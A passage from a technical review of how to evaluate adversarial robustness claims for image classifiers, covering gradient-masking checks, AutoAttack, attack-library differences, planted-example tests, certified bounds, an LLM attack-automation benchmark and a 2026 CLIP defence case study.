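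Most newer compactness defences have not had such scrutiny. There appears to be no published independent retest of Li and colleagues' probabilistically compact loss, of C-LEAD, or of any compactness defence proposed in 2025 or 2026, though one could easily have escaped notice. For now, the evidence for each method comes from the paper that proposed it.

Some papers on margin-based defences do test against strong attacks. *Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes for Adversarially Robust Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (2025) adds class prototypes to adversarial training and reports the highest AutoAttack accuracy among the defences it compares on CIFAR-10. Its headline gains are modest, at 0.91 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.05 on CIFAR-100, and are in the average of clean and AutoAttack accuracy. The paper describes its AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-100 only as competitive, so the gain there may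 be mostly in clean accuracy.

Khan and colleagues discuss the many inflated results that AutoAttack exposed, but they tested their own prototype classifiers with only FGSM, PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack. One of their comparisons is still useful, because even a weak attack shows that a model is vulnerable if it succeeds. They fitted a linear support vector machine, which maximises the margin between classes, to the features of an ordinary MNIST network. Its accuracy collapsed under PGD at a budget of 0.20, and so did the accuracy of an ordinary linear classifier on the same features. Maximising the margin in a fixed feature space was not enough to protect the network at that budget.

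Surviving AutoAttack does not prove robustness either. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) examines a defence that combines predictions from randomly transformed copies of an image at several resolutions. The defence had been tested with AutoAttack and was reported to have 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, but a stronger adaptive attack reduced this to 11%. Random transformations make gradients harder to follow, so the robust accuracy of a deterministic prototype network is probably less likely to be overestimated by this much. Still, the 43.48% for centre loss with adversarial training and the 47.41% for metric learning are upper bounds, and nobody seems to have designed an attack specifically for either model.

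### What these failures imply about margins

A fall in accuracy to 0.00% at 8/255 refutes a claim of robustness at that budget, but it doesn't show that the margins never grew. If a defence tripled every image's margin from 1/255 to 3/255, its accuracy at 8/255 would still be zero.

Something similar may have happened with centre loss, which could have more than doubled a very small input margin even though the claim of 31.4% robust accuracy at 8/255 was false. The Carlini-Wagner attack's loss worked well on the defended network, so there is no particular reason to think that masking caused the rise in mean distance from 0.07 to 0.17. Attacks at budgets of 1/255 or 2/255 would directly test whether the margin grew.

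The failures are more damaging to the idea that separating the features is enough. When an image's features lie on its class centre, an attacker has to move them about 7.5 units to reach the boundary with another class. A typical input perturbation of 0.17 moved them that far, which implies a slope of roughly 44 units of feature distance per unit of input distance. The classes were far apart in feature space, but the features changed so quickly with the input that small changes to the image could cross the gap. The $\lambda$ in Mustafa and colleagues' second proposition was therefore too large for the separation to guarantee robustness at 8/255.

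These results are consistent with input margins as an explanation of robustness. In Pang and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training with cross-entropy raised the mean Carlini-Wagner distance far more than centre loss did. Defences based on adversarial training also kept most of their accuracy when Croce and Hein tested them.

Breaking one trained network also does not rule out every method that uses the same idea. Tramèr and colleagues write that some versions of the techniques behind many of the defences they broke may still improve robustness, but that anyone who claims this has to support it with a strong adaptive evaluation. Neither study found a version of a compactness loss, used without adversarial training, that kept more than 1% accuracy at the budget its authors had chosen.

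## Checks that tell real robustness from apparent robustness

The common checklist for gradient masking includes three comparisons. An iterative attack should succeed more often than a one-step attack because it can adjust the perturbation at each step. A white-box attack should succeed more often than a black-box attack because it has more information about the model. Accuracy should fall to zero as the perturbation budget grows. A model trained with prototype conformity loss passed all three, but AutoAttack still reduced its accuracy almost to zero.

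### What the common checklist misses

Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, applied the checklist to 25 CIFAR-10 networks, with AutoAttack as the reference. These are the accuracies of five of them, at a budget of 8/255 except in the column for PGD without a budget:

| Network | FGSM | PGD | SPSA (black-box) | PGD, no budget | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training with clipped weight updates | 54.0% | 11.5% | 41.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
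| FGSM adversarial training at 16/255 | 77.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD adversarial training at 16/255 | 39.0% | 38.0% | 36.0% | 0.0% | 33.0% |
| Feature scattering | 71.5% | 67.5% | 67.0% | 0.0% | 39.0% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 76.0% | 73.5% | 73.0% | 4.0% | 39.0% |

The network with clipped updates passes every comparison, although none of its 11.5% accuracy under PGD is real robustness. Feature scattering fails only the black-box comparison, and only by half a point, although its accuracy figure is 28 points too high. PGD adversarial training fails the same comparison by two points, although AutoAttack lowered its accuracy by only five points. The network trained on FGSM examples passes because PGD lowers its accuracy by 77 points more than FGSM does, but a gap that large means the first gradient is nearly useless. Gomes therefore also treats a large gap between one-step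 and stronger attacks as a warning.

The first two comparisons only rank one attack against another, and both attacks may be weak. Removing the perturbation budget makes the attacker's task easier, so an attack can succeed without a budget and still miss most of the adversarial examples within 8/255. A failed check, such as the 4% for adversarial interpolation, is more informative than a passed one.

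### Running the same attack harder

To find out whether an attack was too weak, an evaluator can double the number of steps, then the number of random restarts, and record the accuracy after each doubling. If accuracy keeps falling, the earlier figures overstated the model's robustness.

A flat curve is harder to interpret because it can come from a bad step size or from masking. Croce and Hein ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 iterations at seven step sizes. The loss levelled off after a few iterations unless the steps were extremely small, and it levelled off below the value their adaptive version of PGD reached. Masking can also produce a plateau because extra steps don't help an attack that keeps moving in the wrong direction. Against adversarial interpolation, 100 restarts of 400 steps had barely lowered accuracy.

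Changing only the attack's loss can expose apparent robustness, as it did for models trained with the Max-Mahalanobis centre loss. If accuracy doesn't drop, the robustness may still be only apparent, because the old and new attack losses may share a weakness. The Margin Decomposition attack checks for one such weakness.

Rescaling the logits is an even cleaner test because it leaves every prediction unchanged, so any drop in accuracy under attack comes from a stronger attack. A small drop proves little, though, since rescaling lowered accuracy under attack by only six points for the model trained with centre loss.

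For the original Carlini-Wagner attack, the evaluator should search over $c$ for each image and set no limit on distance. If attacking the defended network takes a much larger $c$ but the distances stay the same, the defence has flattened the logits without moving the decision boundary.

The choice of software also matters. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks, allowing each one 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. The table gives success rates on CIFAR-10 for five libraries' implementations of the $L_2$ Carlini-Wagner attack, with no limit on distance. The last column is for k-winners-take-all, a defence that keeps only the largest activations in each layer, which makes the loss surface very rough.

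| Library | Undefended | Adversarial training | k-winners-take-all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foolbox | 100% | 100% | 99.3% |
| AdvLib | 100% | 99.9% | 94.8% |
| CleverHans | 100% | 99.2% | 59.8% |
| TorchAttacks | 100% | 72.9% | 51.4% |
| ART | 99.5% | 61.2% | 36.9% |

The optimiser caused every failed attack here. Someone who used ART with these settings and reported failed attacks as robust accuracy would get 0.5% for the undefended network and 38.8% for the adversarially trained one, instead of zero for both. ART computes the gradients of the two logits separately, which takes two backward passes instead of one, so it uses up its allowance of passes sooner. The adversarially trained network probably has larger input margins, but a longer path to the boundary also takes more steps, so a real gain in robustness and a failed attack can easily occur together.

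Cinà and colleagues score each attack over all budgets at once. Let $A$ be the area under the curve of robust accuracy against budget, $\rho$ the clean accuracy, and $\epsilon_0$ the budget at which the best results from all attacks combined reach zero accuracy. The score is

$$\xi = \frac{\rho\,\epsilon_0 - A_{\text{attack}}}{\rho\,\epsilon_0 - A_{\text{best}}}$$

An attack that finds the closest known adversarial example for every image scores 1. The best $L_2$ attacks on CIFAR-10 averaged 0.929, and no attack in any norm reached 1, so combining attacks still helps. The score can't reveal a weakness that all the attacks share, because the closest known examples come from those same attacks.

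### Attacks that take another route

Score-based attacks, such as SPSA and Square, use the network's outputs but not its gradients. If one of them fools the network on images where a white-box attack failed, the white-box attack was using bad gradients or using good ones badly. If the score-based attack also fails, the evaluator learns much less, because searching thousands of pixels without a gradient takes many queries.

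Decision-based attacks need only the predicted label. They start from an image that the network already assigns to another class and move it towards the original while keeping the wrong label. In the one-dimensional tanh network with $k = 1000$, a score-based attack that starts at 0.1 gets the same logits everywhere nearby. A decision-based attack that starts at $-0.1$ can locate the boundary to within 0.0002 by halving the interval between the two points ten times. On images with thousands of pixels, the attack must also find the right direction, so if it finds only a distant adversarial example, it may just have run out of queries.

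Good source networks for a transfer attack are an undefended network with the same architecture, or the defended network with a suspicious component removed. A successful transfer counts against the defence whatever the source, but a failed one may only mean that the two networks respond to different details of the image. When Pintor and colleagues attacked a JPEG compression defence using adversarial examples made on its undefended classifier, accuracy was between 51% and 74%. Using an approximate gradient for the compression step and a stronger attack reduced accuracy to about 1%.

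If a defence is claimed to separate classes, the most direct test is an attack on its features, like the one that broke centre loss. The evaluator can target the features of individual images from other classes as well as class centres. The evaluator can also measure how far the attack moves the features and compare that with the distance between classes. This attack also fails when the features are saturated, in which case an earlier layer may be a better target.

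### Two controls on the gradients

An evaluator can also check the gradients without running a full attack. For a direction $u$ of length 1, the slope from automatic differentiation should be close to the slope from two nearby evaluations of the loss:

$$u^\top \nabla_x \ell(x) \approx \frac{\ell(x+\eta u) - \ell(x-\eta u)}{2\eta}$$

With a small $\eta$, this tests whether the code computes the derivative correctly, and with $\eta$ near the attack's step size, it tests whether the derivative predicts how the function changes over that distance. Goodfellow's staircase function, which rounds pixels up to multiples of 1/255, fails the test. Its computed derivative at a valid pixel value is 0, but with $\eta = 1/510$ one of the two evaluations lands on the next stair, so the estimated slope is 1.

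The tanh network passes the finite-difference check even though its gradient is useless. At $x = 0.1$ with $k = 1000$, the computed gradient and the finite-difference slope are both zero for every step size $\eta$ up to about 0.09. The check can therefore miss a gradient that is correct but uninformative, although it does detect incorrect gradients.

The other control replaces the gradient with random noise at every step and keeps the budget, step size and number of steps the same. In a linear model that takes CIFAR-10 images as input and has weights of equal size, a gradient-sign step typically shifts the score about 55 times as far as a step with random signs. If an attack with real gradients does no better than one with noise, it is only a random search, and its failure is not evidence of robustness.

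On a very robust network, both versions of the attack may fail at a small budget, so the evaluator should repeat the comparison at larger budgets. An attack whose gradients easily outperform noise can still miss most adversarial examples, so this control can detect severe masking but can't rule out milder masking.

### AutoAttack and certified bounds

AutoAttack combines several of these checks. It runs four attacks with fixed settings:

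- APGD with cross-entropy takes 100 steps from one starting point.
- APGD with a targeted DLR loss takes 100 steps towards each of nine wrong classes.
- FAB looks for the nearest boundary crossing, with 100 steps for each of nine wrong classes.
- Square Attack makes 5,000 queries in a random search that uses no gradients.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. APGD is a version of PGD that sets its own step size. It starts with steps of twice the budget and reviews its progress at fixed checkpoints. If fewer than 75% of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and returns to the best image so far. For a target class $t$, the DLR loss becomes

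$$-\frac{f_y(x) - f_t(x)}{f_{(1)}(x) - \frac{1}{2}\big(f_{(3)}(x) + f_{(4)}(x)\big)}$$

which requires at least four classes.

The four attacks (cross-entropy, DLR, FAB and Square) fail on different defences. On one CIFAR-10 network, FAB left 58.13% accuracy and Square left 71.43%, while the DLR attack left 0.53%. On MNIST, Square was the strongest of the four on all nine networks. The DLR attack was never more than 12 points worse than the best of the four, while the worst shortfalls were 59 points for FAB, 70 for Square and 89 for cross-entropy.

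AutoAttack's settings are fixed, so an evaluator can't choose weak ones, but the attack also can't adapt to a defence. None of its component attacks targets hidden features or replaces a step that has no useful derivative. On k-winners-take-all, Croce and Hein measured 18.50% accuracy with AutoAttack. Pintor and colleagues reduced accuracy to 9% on 100 images by averaging the gradient over 2,000 random points near each image, which smooths the rough loss surface. AutoAttack also badly overestimated the robustness of two defences that use randomness, the ensemble of Boytsov and colleagues and "Ensemble Everything Everywhere".

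An attack can only show an upper limit on robust accuracy, while a certified bound gives a lower limit by counting only images for which it is proven that no perturbation within the budget changes the label. Croce and Hein tested one MNIST network whose robust accuracy is certified to be at least 93.32% at a budget of 0.3. The network's original paper had reported 96.38% under attack, and AutoAttack lowered this to 93.96%. No future attack can therefore lower the result by more than another 0.64 points.

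A low certified figure doesn't show that a network is fragile, because the proof method may be too loose. Certified training has also lagged behind adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at large perturbation budgets. And the proof depends on correct software. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) notes that a benchmark for neural network verifiers exposed bugs in three established verifiers.

### Indicators of attack failure

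A failed attack leaves traces that an evaluator can check automatically. Pintor and colleagues define six indicators, each with a remedy:

| Indicator | Condition for an alarm | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero, or computing it returns an error | Approximate the faulty step |
| Unstable predictions | The loss differs by at least 10% on average at 100 random points within an $L_2$ distance of 0.001 | Average the loss over many random points |
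| Silent success | The attack found an adversarial example but returned a different image | Return the best image |
| Incomplete optimisation | The last 10 steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | Use more steps or larger ones |
| Transfer failure | The example fools a stand-in model but not the defence | Attack the complete defence |
| Unconstrained failure | The attack fails even without a budget | Change the loss |

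To save computation, the evaluator checks the first two indicators on ten images before running the attack, since bad gradients would waste the whole run. The evaluator then checks the next three using the records of the finished attack. If the attack still fails and none of the indicators explains why, the evaluator runs it without a budget on ten images.

Pintor and colleagues examined seven defences using indicators that flag failed attacks. At least one indicator flagged the original evaluation of every defence, while none flagged the evaluations of an undefended network and an adversarially trained one. After the researchers corrected the attacks, no defence kept more than 9% accuracy. The indicators for incomplete optimisation and unconstrained failure still flagged the evaluation of k-winners-take-all, so its 9% may be too high.

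The unconstrained attack is the hardest of the six checks to interpret. It also failed on at least two of ten images for each of six other robust models, including MMA, and Pintor and colleagues conclude that all six evaluations are unreliable. But Gomes ran PGD with no limit on perturbation size on what appears to be one of these models, by Carmon and colleagues, and reduced its accuracy to zero, so the failures may come from how the attack was set up. An attack that misses distant adversarial examples for a few images could also give a good estimate of robustness at 8/255.

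The absence of alarms doesn't prove robustness either. Pintor and colleagues compare their method to software testing, which can find known kinds of bugs but can't show that a program has none.

### Planting an adversarial example

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, test the attack instead of the defence. They modify the defended network so that an adversarial example certainly exists within the budget, then check whether the attack finds one. For each test image, the procedure is:

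1. Sample random points well inside the budget and others on its edge.
2. Keep the network's feature layers, but train a new linear layer to separate the inner points from the edge points.
3. Skip the image unless the new layer separates them perfectly. Otherwise, every edge point is a known adversarial example.
4. Scale the new logits to the range of the old ones, so that any trouble with saturation remains.
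5. Run the original attack, and also a random search with about as many queries.

An attack passes this test if it finds the planted adversarial example for at least 95% of the images. The attacks first used to evaluate 13 defences failed for 11 of them, including prototype conformity loss and Max-Mahalanobis centre loss. Another of the 11 was a defence by Sarkar and colleagues that nobody had broken. The original attack on it found the planted example only 4% of the time, because the evaluation code let the network's normalisation statistics change during the attack. With those statistics frozen and 75 steps instead of 20, the attack passed, and the defence's accuracy under attack fell from 60.15% to 1% or less.

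The evaluator can make the test harder by moving the new boundary closer to the planted examples, which leaves a smaller region for the attack to find. On the prototype conformity network, this reduced the success of the original PGD attack and of APGD, while FAB still succeeded every time. Against the real defence, PGD had left 32.32% accuracy, APGD 8.16% and FAB 0.71%, so the planted test correctly identified the strongest attack. But even a good attack can fail a test that is too hard.

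The two bad evaluations that passed show what the test can't detect. In one, the attack pushed images away from the predicted class instead of the true class, so it sometimes corrected the network's mistakes. The planted classifier makes no mistakes on clean images, so the test couldn't expose this error. In the other, an evaluation of feature scattering, the test was too easy for a pass to mean much, since random search alone succeeded more than 75% of the time.

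### Automating the attacker

Several of these checks end with the advice to design a better attack, which takes expertise. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measures whether language models can do this work. The model receives a defence's paper and code and must produce adversarial images. The benchmark contains 51 defence implementations from research code and 24 simplified ones from a course on evaluating robustness. Scoring is automatic, since it only requires running the defence on the images.

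An agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the course exercises but only 13% of the research implementations. The best agent on the research implementations broke 21%. Adding a published attack paper to the model's input did not significantly improve its success. These results are from early 2025 and don't reliably indicate what current models can do. A successful automated attack is as convincing as a human one because anyone can check the images, but a failed attack of either kind doesn't settle whether the defense is robust.

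Talluri describes a test suite that screens for gradient masking before running expensive attacks, and reports that 92% of the configurations it flagged did mask their gradients. That figure doesn't show how many masking configurations the suite missed. The suite also ranks models by how well their features separate the classes, and on a public CIFAR-10 leaderboard this ranking had a Kendall correlation of at least 0.81 with AutoAttack's. Screening compactness defences this way would be risky, because it relies on separated features being a sign of robustness. The collapsed networks of Su and colleagues had nearly ideal separation on their training images but no robustness.

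### A case from 2026: closed-loop prompting

*Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defends CLIP with a method called CLBP. CLBP generates extra inputs for the image encoder from the text descriptions of the classes, then adjusts the descriptions using the resulting image features. It repeats this for 32 randomly altered views of the image and combines the predictions.

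Under an $L_\infty$ attack with the margin loss at a budget of 1/255, CLBP averaged 60.40% accuracy over eight datasets. SCC, the earlier defence that repairs images at test time, averaged 53.40%. The paper gives the lead as 10.0 points, but these averages differ by 7.0. Liu and colleagues conclude that the gain extends to margin-based attacks.

They also varied the number of restarts, running 100-step PGD at the same budget on versions of CLBP trained with 16 images per class. When restarts increased from one to eight, accuracy fell from 85.2% to 54.9% on OxfordPets, a dataset of cat and dog breeds, and from 57.6% to 37.8% on DTD, a dataset of textures.

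Against an attacker with eight tries, the single-restart figure for OxfordPets is therefore at least 30 points too high. Accuracy fell with every increase in restarts, including the last, so 54.9% is an upper bound. More restarts would probably lower accuracy further, but the curve doesn't show where it would settle. If each restart had the same independent chance of fooling the model on every image, only $0.852^8$, or about 28%, of the images would have survived. The observed 54.9% means that some images resist much more consistently than others, though perhaps only against this attack.

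The cause of the fall is less clear, because the defence is random. Each restart may find a better perturbation, or it may only add another chance for the network to misclassify the image on new views. An evaluator could separate these two effects by classifying each clean image eight times with fresh views and counting an error if any of the eight is wrong. Retesting the successful adversarial images on new views would also help.

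The curve shows that one run of a gradient attack can greatly overestimate the robustness of this kind of defence. It doesn't measure the Carlini-Wagner score, which came from a version trained only on ImageNet. Changing the loss, as the margin attack does, would not fix a problem with the search or the randomness.

Another test in the paper suggests that some of the apparent robustness comes from randomness. The attacker redraws the random views at each step and averages the gradient over one or four draws. On DTD, the version trained with 16 images per class kept 22.93% accuracy with one draw and 19.28% with four, compared with 57.57% in the main results for the same number of steps and budget. Averaging can't explain most of that gap, since the 22.93% also comes from a single draw. Three rival defences with fixed prompts kept between 31% and 33% under ordinary PGD, though a stronger attack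 might lower their scores too.

Liu and colleagues argue that the gain did not come from masked gradients, because CLBP stayed ahead of R-TPT, another defence that combines random views, when the attack averaged its gradients. But with four draws, the lead on DTD was only two points for the 16-image versions, and masking could inflate both scores. They also point out that CLBP is fully differentiable, but so was the denoiser of Boytsov and colleagues. Liu and colleagues' version of AutoAttack used only the two APGD attacks, so it included no gradient-free attack.

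CLBP may still offer a real gain on OxfordPets, where it kept 54.9% after eight restarts, while the best other prompt defence kept 41.0% after one. Testing with more restarts, more draws per step and a gradient-free attack would show how much of that lead is real.

### A protocol for a claimed Carlini-Wagner gain

The evaluator should apply each step to the defended network and to one trained in the same way but without the margin term. Otherwise the evaluator might credit the margin term with a real gain that came from adversarial training or some other difference.

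1. Write down what the score means, including the norm, the budget, the loss, the number of steps and restarts, the search over $c$ and the software library. Convert distances into robust accuracy at several budgets.
2. Run the attack without a budget. If it misses any image, repair it before interpreting its results.
3. Check the gradients for zeros and instability, compare them with finite differences, and run the noise control. Approximate any step that has no useful derivative, and average over any randomness.
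4. Repeat the attack with rescaled logits, a wider search over $c$ and several step sizes. Then double the steps and restarts until two further doublings barely change the accuracy.
5. Change only the loss, trying cross-entropy, the margin loss and DLR, and target each wrong class in turn. Attack the features as well.
6. Run AutoAttack, a decision-based attack and transfer attacks. For each image, keep the closest adversarial example that any attack found.
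7. Plant adversarial examples and confirm that the strongest attack finds them when random search usually doesn't.
8. Ask someone outside the project to design an adaptive attack, and compute a certified bound if the network allows it.

The comparison should also include small perturbation budgets, because a small real gain may not show at 8/255. The table lists common patterns of results and the explanations they support.

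| Result | Explanation it favours | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The attack fails on some images even without a budget | A weak attack or masked gradients | Whether those images are robust at a small budget |
| Accuracy falls when only the logit scale changes | Masking by a saturated softmax | How much robustness remains |
| Accuracy falls when only the loss changes | Masking, or a loss that suits the defence badly | Whether a further loss would lower it again |
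| Accuracy keeps falling with more steps or restarts | A weak attack | Whether randomness or a rough loss surface made it weak |
| Gradient-free or transferred examples fool images that the white-box attack could not | Masked gradients or a poorly run white-box attack | Which of the two, until the white-box attack is repaired |
| The defended network needs a larger $c$, but the distances stay the same | Flatter logits | Whether a better attack would find shorter distances |
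| The classes separate further, but the shortest distances stay the same | A steeper feature map that cancels the separation | Whether limiting the slope would produce a gain |
| The shortest distances grow under every attack, and the planted test gives no warning | A larger input margin | Whether an adaptive attack would remove the gain |
| The certified bound exceeds the other network's accuracy under attack | A larger input margin, with proof at that budget | Other norms and larger budgets |
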